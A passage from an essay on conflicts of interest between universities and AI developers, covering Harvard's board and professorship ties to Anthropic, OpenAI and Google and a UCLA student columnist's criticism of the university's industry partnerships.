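Harvard has ties to AI developers at other levels as well. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of its highest governing body since 2019, served on Anthropic's trust from January 2026 until August, when he became the company's first global affairs officer. In 2024 the university launched its Catalyst Professorships to encourage professors to keep relationships with the private sector. Of the first three holders, Boaz Barak also works at OpenAI and Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. Harvard therefore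 promotes some of the ties it also has to regulate. Doing both is consistent if it believes good rules can make the ties safe, but promoting the ties gives it a reason to think its rules are good enough.

### A student's criticism at UCLA

Amelia Zai, a student columnist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued in the Daily Bruin that researchers who work with AI companies must consider the consequences, even when this challenges their own ambitions (*UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*, November 12, 2026). She pointed to a $125 million semiconductor centre that UCLA's engineering school had launched with Meta and four chip and software companies, and to computer science labs that work with Amazon and the delivery company Coco Robotics.

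Zai was mainly concerned that competition leads developers to neglect the risks, and that UCLA's researchers could contribute to this. She did not accuse any researcher of slanting a result. Lucy Avetisyan, co-chair of the university's AI committee, replied in an emailed statement that "the field needs people who can both build these systems and question them".

Many defenders of dual roles would agree with Avetisyan, but researchers who hold both roles need to be able to publish questions as freely as inventions, and a general statement can't guarantee that. UCLA could offer stronger assurance by publishing the terms of its company partnerships, including any right to review or delay papers. If students in a UCLA lab then found a serious weakness in one of Meta's models, they would already know whether the university's agreement with Meta gave the company any say over their paper.
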